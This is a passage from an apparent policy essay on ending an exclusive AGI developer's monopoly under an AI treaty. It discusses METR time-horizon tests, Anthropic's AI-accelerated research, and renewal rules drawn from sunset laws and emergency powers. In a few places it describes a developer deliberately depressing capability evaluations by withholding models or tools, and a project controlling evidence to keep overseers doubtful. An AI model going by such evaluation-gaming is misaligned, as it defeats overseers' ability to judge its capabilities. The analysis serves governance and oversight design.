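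Critics doubt that much about real work can be inferred from the time horizon. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that every task has to be one a computer can score and that none involves working with other agents. Witkin also considers the sample of people whose times set the scale too small and unrepresentative. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The tasks that models completed reliably there were much shorter, and at OpenAI their length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

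If Naam is right, a time-horizon trigger would go off well before AI could do the work that the time horizon was supposed to represent. Data on real work might be a better basis, but the companies own most of it.

### When the developer controls the evidence

Anthropic's safety policy contains a capability trigger, which is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In 2026, people disagreed about whether the company had reached the trigger. In August, it said it didn't believe its models had, and it let METR examine internal data for 11 weeks to check.

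Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times as fast, so Anthropic may or may not have reached the line. METR also attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. On its best guess, Anthropic had reached the line if the total speed-up counts, but not quite if only AI's contribution does, since that gives about 1.8 years of progress in one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had reached it, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

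Outsiders could not settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Much of the evidence also came from models that only Anthropic could use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three models that the company had finished training between July and October but had not released. Anyone who tested only public models would have missed much of the acceleration.

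Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, but the company still decided who got access and what the public could read. MAGIC, with its secure facility and non-disclosure agreements, would have even more control over both.

At present, AI companies compete for the longest time horizons, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and they give METR free computing credits in exchange for help with testing. But if a high score would end a company's monopoly, the company would want a low score. It could keep its best model out of the tests or give the tested model poor software tools. Independent testers would help only if they could choose which models to test and had their own budget and computers.

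### End provisions in current proposals

Forethought's draft treaty combines a capability trigger with a date. The treaty is explicitly interim, and its members must make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* gives a reason for a time limit. The first AGI project might grow into something like a world government, so its founders should avoid fixing its constitution permanently before they know what they are creating.

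Forethought's definition of AGI is unusually strict. The system must do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, and do them more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. A system could outperform every AI researcher and still not qualify because it was too expensive, so the five-year term might start long after the project had become extremely powerful. The draft also doesn't say who would appoint the expert committee that might have to start the term.

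Finke looked for a better model in earlier agreements, including the main nuclear arms treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate change and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. None of them sets conditions for ending the treaty once it has done its job. Their exit terms mainly cover members that want to leave before then. Drafters of an AI treaty with such a condition would have little precedent to follow.

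Besides accuracy and verifiability, Finke grades possible conditions on sovereignty, meaning how far governments keep a realistic way out if they change their minds, and on precedent in earlier treaties:

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
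| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| A set date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions agreed later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Only progress in preparedness (safety research and society's ability to cope with AI) scores high on accuracy. Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion and sovereignty the second most important. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments might care more about keeping their freedom to leave.

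Some of these grades seem generous. Finke rates the absence of AI incidents high on verifiability but notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose.

Finke recommends that members limit AI development for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members couldn't agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A member could also leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. The notice period is four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

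The plan appears to expire by default, since an extension needs agreement. A government that wanted to resume the race could therefore reject every proposed condition and wait for the plan to expire. Finke suggests that the consent of a smaller group of members might be enough to extend it. That would solve this problem but might drive away governments outside the group.

Scher and colleagues propose conditions for lifting the restrictions but no date. Members might first want a field of safety research with years of success, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. Leaders could add other conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk a lot but might not be enough.

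The draft treaty has no end date, with a review conference every three years. Amendments need consensus on a council that would initially consist of the United States and China, so either government could keep the restrictions in place. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large collections of AI chips.

Neither Finke's plan nor the one by Scher and colleagues gives anyone a monopoly, and every developer is free to proceed when the limits end. But both plans list a global project among the conditions for ending the limits, and Finke assumes that everyone outside the project would remain restricted after it was set up. Meeting that condition would therefore create an exclusive developer, whose right would need its own rule for when it ends.

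### Whichever is first, or whichever is later?

A fixed date is certain to arrive, but the right may end at the wrong time if AI develops faster or slower than the drafters expected. A capability trigger can adjust for the pace of AI, but it requires a good test and an unbiased judge who is willing to decide. Drafters can also combine the two. If the right ends on whichever comes first, it can't outlast the date. If it ends on whichever comes later, it lasts at least until the date and continues after that until the trigger occurs.

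Forethought uses the first version. The table compares the deadlines it would produce with those from the same trigger and date under a "whichever is later" rule:

| Committee recognises AGI in | Five years after AGI or 2045, whichever is sooner | The same, whichever is later |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2034 | 2045 |
| 2036 | 2041 | 2045 |
| 2043 | 2045 | 2048 |
| 2050 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Never | 2045 | No deadline |

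"Whichever is sooner" protects members if the committee never recognises AGI, and it limits what the project can gain from delay. If AGI arrived in 2030 but the committee did not recognise it until 2040, the deadline would move from 2035 to 2045, and further delay would not extend it. Ten years is still a long extension. A treaty signed in 2027 would have 18 years to run before the backstop date, enough for 54 doublings at four months each.

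Combining a trigger with a date reduces the risk of ending the right too early or the risk of ending it too late, but increases the other. Suppose each has an independent 30% chance of coming too early. If the right ends at whichever comes first, it has a 51% chance of ending too early (1 − 0.7²). If it ends at whichever comes later, that chance falls to 9% (0.3²), because both would have to be early. But the chance of ending too late rises from 49% to 91%, ignoring the small chance of ending at exactly the right moment.

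The effect also depends on what the trigger measures. Forethought's clock starts when AI becomes powerful, so the monopoly comes up for renegotiation five years later even if nobody has learned to control the technology. Scher and colleagues list safety conditions instead. If a date were added to these conditions and the rule were "whichever is first", developers could be let back in while the danger remained. A "whichever is later" rule would stop governments from declaring AI safe after six months under industry pressure, but it wouldn't help if whoever judged the conditions was never satisfied.

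## What does the renewal record imply for an exclusive AGI developer?

Forethought's draft would make members renegotiate by 2045 at the latest, and they could well decide to keep the monopoly. Many other holders have won one renewal after another, and an exclusive AGI developer such as MAGIC might do the same. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. Governments renew most of the bodies they review.
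2. Holders influence the decision.
3. MAGIC would have more influence than most holders.

If all three are true, a renewable term may amount to a permanent one. If members review the right every five years, with a 10% chance of ending it each time, it will last 50 years on average, or 500 years if the chance is 1%. When AI is advancing quickly, even 20 years might be as good as permanent, because the holder could gain a lead that no later vote would undo.

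### Do most bodies survive review?

The record supports this premise best for bodies whose work is never finished, such as state agencies. Most of Israel's temporary laws expired, but its parliament has kept a state of emergency in place for decades. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), which proposes limits on emergency powers after terrorist attacks, notes that it had been in force since Israel's creation. An emergency can last no more than a year under Israeli law, but a simple majority can renew it as often as it likes.

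A country that fears attack can always find a reason to renew for another year. MAGIC would be in a similar position, because its members would create it to prevent a danger with no obvious end.

### Do holders bring about their own renewal?

According to the Archbridge Institute, an American think tank, state agencies learned to survive sunset reviews, which then became routine. Its evidence is about 60 years of state data, in which the economic gains from sunset laws tapered off about five years after adoption. The estimated gain, 27% of income per person within ten years, is hard to believe, and it shrinks under stricter comparisons. The gains may also have faded because the first reviews had already closed the agencies nobody needed.

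A holder may win renewal without influencing anyone. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal of a temporary policy depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply if it lapsed, not on the temporary policy itself. For MAGIC, the alternative might be an open race that such legislators would not accept, so the conclusion could be true even if the second premise is weak.

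### Why MAGIC would have unusual influence

MAGIC would control much of the evidence about whether it was still needed. Under Miotti's plan, MAGIC would study how to control advanced AI and how to stop others from developing it illegally, and it could also develop the tests for dangerous abilities. Members would learn how dangerous AI was, and how many outsiders were breaking the rules, from an organisation whose exclusivity depended on the answers. Legislators who doubt a lottery agency's report can ask shopkeepers and players, but nobody outside MAGIC could legally train a comparable model to check its claims.

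Secrecy would make checking harder still. Under the plan by Hausenloy and colleagues, scientists would work in separate compartments and could go to prison for disclosing classified information, so even an insider might know only part of the work. Many countries would join the ban on training but not the most advanced research. Most of the governments overseeing MAGIC would therefore depend on what its managers showed them, although Miotti expects it to allow democratic oversight of AI.

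In Forethought's draft, the voting members would also receive profits in proportion to their investment and could buy advanced chips. Non-member countries that obey the training limit would get a share of the profits too, and could pay to use some of the models. Today's AI companies would otherwise have reason to oppose a monopoly, but the project would hire one or more of them to build AGI, and the largest could buy equity. All of these groups would have something to lose if the monopoly ended.

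Members would also decide, by a two-thirds vote, whether an outside country was "in good standing". A country without that status would lose all AI-related trade. Under the draft, members couldn't withdraw the status merely because a government criticised the project, but a small country might still hesitate to campaign against renewal.

### Who would oppose renewal?

AI companies that got no contract would lobby against renewal, and a member state with a strong AI company and a small share of the profits might agree with them. This opposition could be much stronger than what a typical state agency faces, and it is the best reason to doubt that MAGIC would be renewed every time.

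Countries outside the treaty would have no vote, so they would have to apply pressure in other ways. Finke estimates that the United States leads China, the next closest country, by about seven months. If China stayed outside and seemed to be catching up, members might abandon a ban that mostly held back their own companies. Or they might see MAGIC as their best defence, much as British governments saw the East India Company during wars with France. The second response seems more likely while MAGIC is ahead, so a powerful opponent could help it win renewal.

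### What would a renewal tell outsiders?

Renewal might also be the right decision, because training large models might still be dangerous when the term ends. In that case, a long series of renewals would mean that the treaty was working, but an outsider could hardly distinguish it from a series that members granted out of habit or self-interest.

The following figures are only an illustration. Suppose members renew in 95% of cases where renewal is warranted and 80% of cases where it isn't. An outsider who starts out 50% confident that renewal is warranted then learns that members have renewed. By Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a belief, the outsider's confidence should become

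(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 54%

The outsider has learned almost nothing from the renewal, because it was likely whether or not it was warranted. A refusal would have been much more informative, lowering the outsider's confidence that renewal was warranted from 50% to 20%.

The result depends mainly on how often members renew when they shouldn't. The table holds the other rate at 95%. Its last column gives the average number of extra terms the holder gets after its exclusivity is no longer warranted, assuming the danger doesn't return.

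| Renewal rate when not warranted | Confidence after a renewal | Confidence after a refusal | Average unneeded terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 50% | 19 |
| 80% | 54% | 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 66% | 9% | 1 |
| 20% | 83% | 6% | 0.25 |

With five-year terms and an 80% renewal rate, the monopoly would last an average of 20 years longer than necessary. Lowering the renewal rate to 50% would reduce that average to five years.

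The effect of a renewal also depends on how confident the outsider was beforehand. With the original figures, one renewal would raise 80% confidence to 83%, and 20% to 23%. Five renewals in a row would raise the outsider's confidence from 50% to 70%, but only if each decision were independent of the others. If MAGIC supplied the evidence every time, the later renewals would raise it much less.

At the 95% rate, members would have a 19% chance of wrongly ending the right at one of four reviews, even if renewal remained warranted throughout. A 99% rate would reduce that chance to 4%.

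### How sure should members be before ending the right?

Members will rarely be certain that other developers are safe. How much doubt they should accept depends on the harm each mistake would do. Suppose, again as an illustration, that ending the right too early would do nine times as much harm as renewing it for an unneeded term. If *p* is the chance that ending it is safe, the expected harm is 9 × (1 − *p*) from ending it and *p* from renewing it. Ending it is better only when *p* is above 90%.

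If ending exclusivity too early is *k* times as bad as ending it too late, members should end it only if they are more than *k*/(*k* + 1) confident that this is right. The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 75% if ending too early is three times as bad, and 99% if it is 99 times as bad.

At a ratio of nine to one, MAGIC would only have to keep members from becoming more than 90% sure that the danger had passed, rather than show that AI was still dangerous. An organisation that controlled most of the evidence could probably maintain that much doubt for a long time without lying.

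The ratio depends partly on the length of the next term. If it is nine to one for a five-year renewal, it could be 45 to one for a one-year renewal, because an unneeded one-year renewal might do only a fifth as much harm. The threshold would then be about 98%. A one-year renewal would therefore be easy to defend every year, even after the total harm had become large.

Some people would choose a much lower ratio. If another term could make MAGIC too powerful for its members to shut down, renewing by mistake might be as bad as restarting the race, in which case the threshold would fall to 50%. Members who agreed on the chance of an accident could still disagree about renewal because some feared concentrated power more than others.

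### A maximum total duration

The simplest remedy is to forbid renewal after a certain number of years. In the Roman Republic, a dictator could hold emergency powers for only six months, and nobody could renew the term. According to Ackerman, Rome had about 90 dictators over 300 years, and none broke this rule. The rule was easier to keep because the consuls, who appointed dictators, served for only a year and couldn't appoint themselves, so they had little reason to create a dictatorship unless they needed one.

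A modern example is Poland's constitution, which lets the president declare an emergency for up to 90 days, with one extension of up to 60 days. Ackerman rejects this design because the powers end even if the emergency doesn't, which encourages governments to break the law. If members of an AI treaty still believed on the final date that a race would be catastrophic, they would probably ignore the date or set up the same monopoly under a new name.

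Someone also has to choose the maximum. Kysar (2011) doubts that lawmakers can work out the most effective length for a sunset clause, and lawmakers usually know more about the subject of their legislation than anyone knows about the future of AI.

### Shorter successive terms

Shorter terms would let members correct a mistake sooner. If the 80% renewal rate in the illustration stayed the same, one-year terms would reduce the average length of an unneeded monopoly from 20 years to four. But shorter terms would create more chances to end the right too early. With a 5% chance of a wrongful refusal at each review, the risk of wrongly ending the right within 20 years would rise from 19% with five-year terms to 64% with one-year terms.

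In practice, renewal rates would probably change. Members might take yearly votes less seriously, and each vote would be easier to win because it would grant only one more year. Israel's state of emergency, which is limited to one year at a time, has been renewed for decades.

### Rising majorities

Ackerman's own remedy is a "supermajoritarian escalator". A simple majority of the legislature could keep an emergency going for two or three months, but the next two months would need 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and any later extension 80%. Legislators who want to end the emergency could vote for it at first, when the public is frightened, and later say they had supported it long enough. A government that knew it would soon need the opposition's votes would also have a reason to use its powers gently.

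South Africa's constitution, reproduced by Acts Online, requires a majority in the National Assembly for the first extension of a state of emergency and 60% for each later one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government closed schools and confined people to their homes without declaring a state of emergency. It instead used a disaster law that lets a single minister extend the special powers by a month at a time without a vote.

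In *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs and Others* (2026), an opposition party argued before the Constitutional Court of South Africa that the state of disaster was in effect a state of emergency. The judges rejected this argument by six to three, mainly because a state of disaster doesn't allow the government to depart from the Bill of Rights. The government may have had good reasons to use the milder law, but doing so also let it avoid the 60% vote. Governments that couldn't get enough votes to renew MAGIC's right might similarly use export controls on chips to keep outsiders from training large models.

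Requiring a larger majority for each renewal also works better for terrorism than for AI. Ackerman expects the danger to fade after an attack, and the legislature can declare a new emergency after another one. The danger from AI may grow, and member states might be unable to restore a monopoly once several developers had AGI. The decision to end the right may call for 90% confidence, but under an 80% rule, states with just over 20% of the votes could end it even if everyone else was sure that this was unsafe.

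### A reviewer with its own access

Ackerman recognises that an escalator would tempt a government to hide its mistakes, because it would need more and more votes from its opponents. He would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. The opposition would propose three candidates for chair, and the majority would choose the one it found least offensive. Each committee would have immediate access to every document and would report to the legislature before each vote, in secret if necessary.

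An AI treaty could give most of the seats on a review body to states with little share in the project's profits. It could also let the reviewers enter the laboratories, question staff privately and run their own tests. Such a body could lower the rate of unneeded renewals more than most remedies, because it would rely less on MAGIC for evidence.

But every additional person with access could leak or steal something. The reviewers would also need experts, and most people who understood the newest models would work for MAGIC or have signed its non-compete clauses.

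A small group might miss dangers too. Finke describes a test in which people with a strong incentive spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, but nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the organisers opened a challenge to everyone, several people did so within five days. MAGIC couldn't let the public attack its most powerful models.

### A burden of proof on the holder

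Members could require MAGIC to prove that its exclusivity was still necessary, and end the right if the evidence was inconclusive. This would give MAGIC a reason to disclose what it knew. The Archbridge Institute recommends something similar for sunset laws, with a positive vote for every renewal and a renewal procedure that takes real effort. The telephone cases suggest that changing who has to prove what can decide the result.

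It would also lead to the more dangerous outcome in unclear cases. If members should be 90% sure before they end the right, they should renew it when the evidence is inconclusive. A more limited rule would require MAGIC to prove only what it could reasonably be expected to know, such as that it had given reviewers all its test results and followed its own safety rules. If MAGIC couldn't prove this, members could replace its managers or move the work to another operator without letting everyone train large models. That might be hard if nobody else could run the project.

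### A narrower right at each renewal

Members could also give up part of the exclusive right at each renewal, as Parliament did with the East India Company's trade, so that MAGIC couldn't keep its whole monopoly just by winning the vote. Finke envisages raising the compute limit gradually instead of removing it in one final decision. If the limit rose tenfold at each renewal, outsiders could train somewhat larger models, and members could see the effects before raising it again.

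However, because algorithms keep improving, a tenfold increase in the limit might open far more of the field than members intended. They could lower the limit again after an accident, but they couldn't recall a model that people had already copied. A holder with influence over the schedule would also give up the least valuable work first and the most powerful systems last, so members might never take that last and most important step.

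### A short extension after deadlock

A deadlocked vote is weak evidence of whether ending the right is safe. Congress passed two short extensions of the surveillance law Section 702 before it lapsed. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the first would give legislators time to settle their differences (Kim, 2026, *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law*). They hadn't done so when it ran out, and the House passed the second by 261 votes to 111 (KIOS, 2026, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*).

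These extensions needed votes, so they stopped once the deadlock was bad enough to block those votes too. An AI treaty could instead extend the right automatically, once, for three months. Meanwhile, MAGIC could keep running its existing models but not train larger ones, and members' profits would be withheld. This would give members who benefited from the project a reason to settle.

Members who preferred the existing arrangement might still cause a deadlock to get the extra three months, and they could do so repeatedly if the treaty allowed more than one extension. Allowing only one extension avoids that but only postpones the same choice. A three-month pause in training would also use up almost half of a seven-month lead over a rival outside the treaty.
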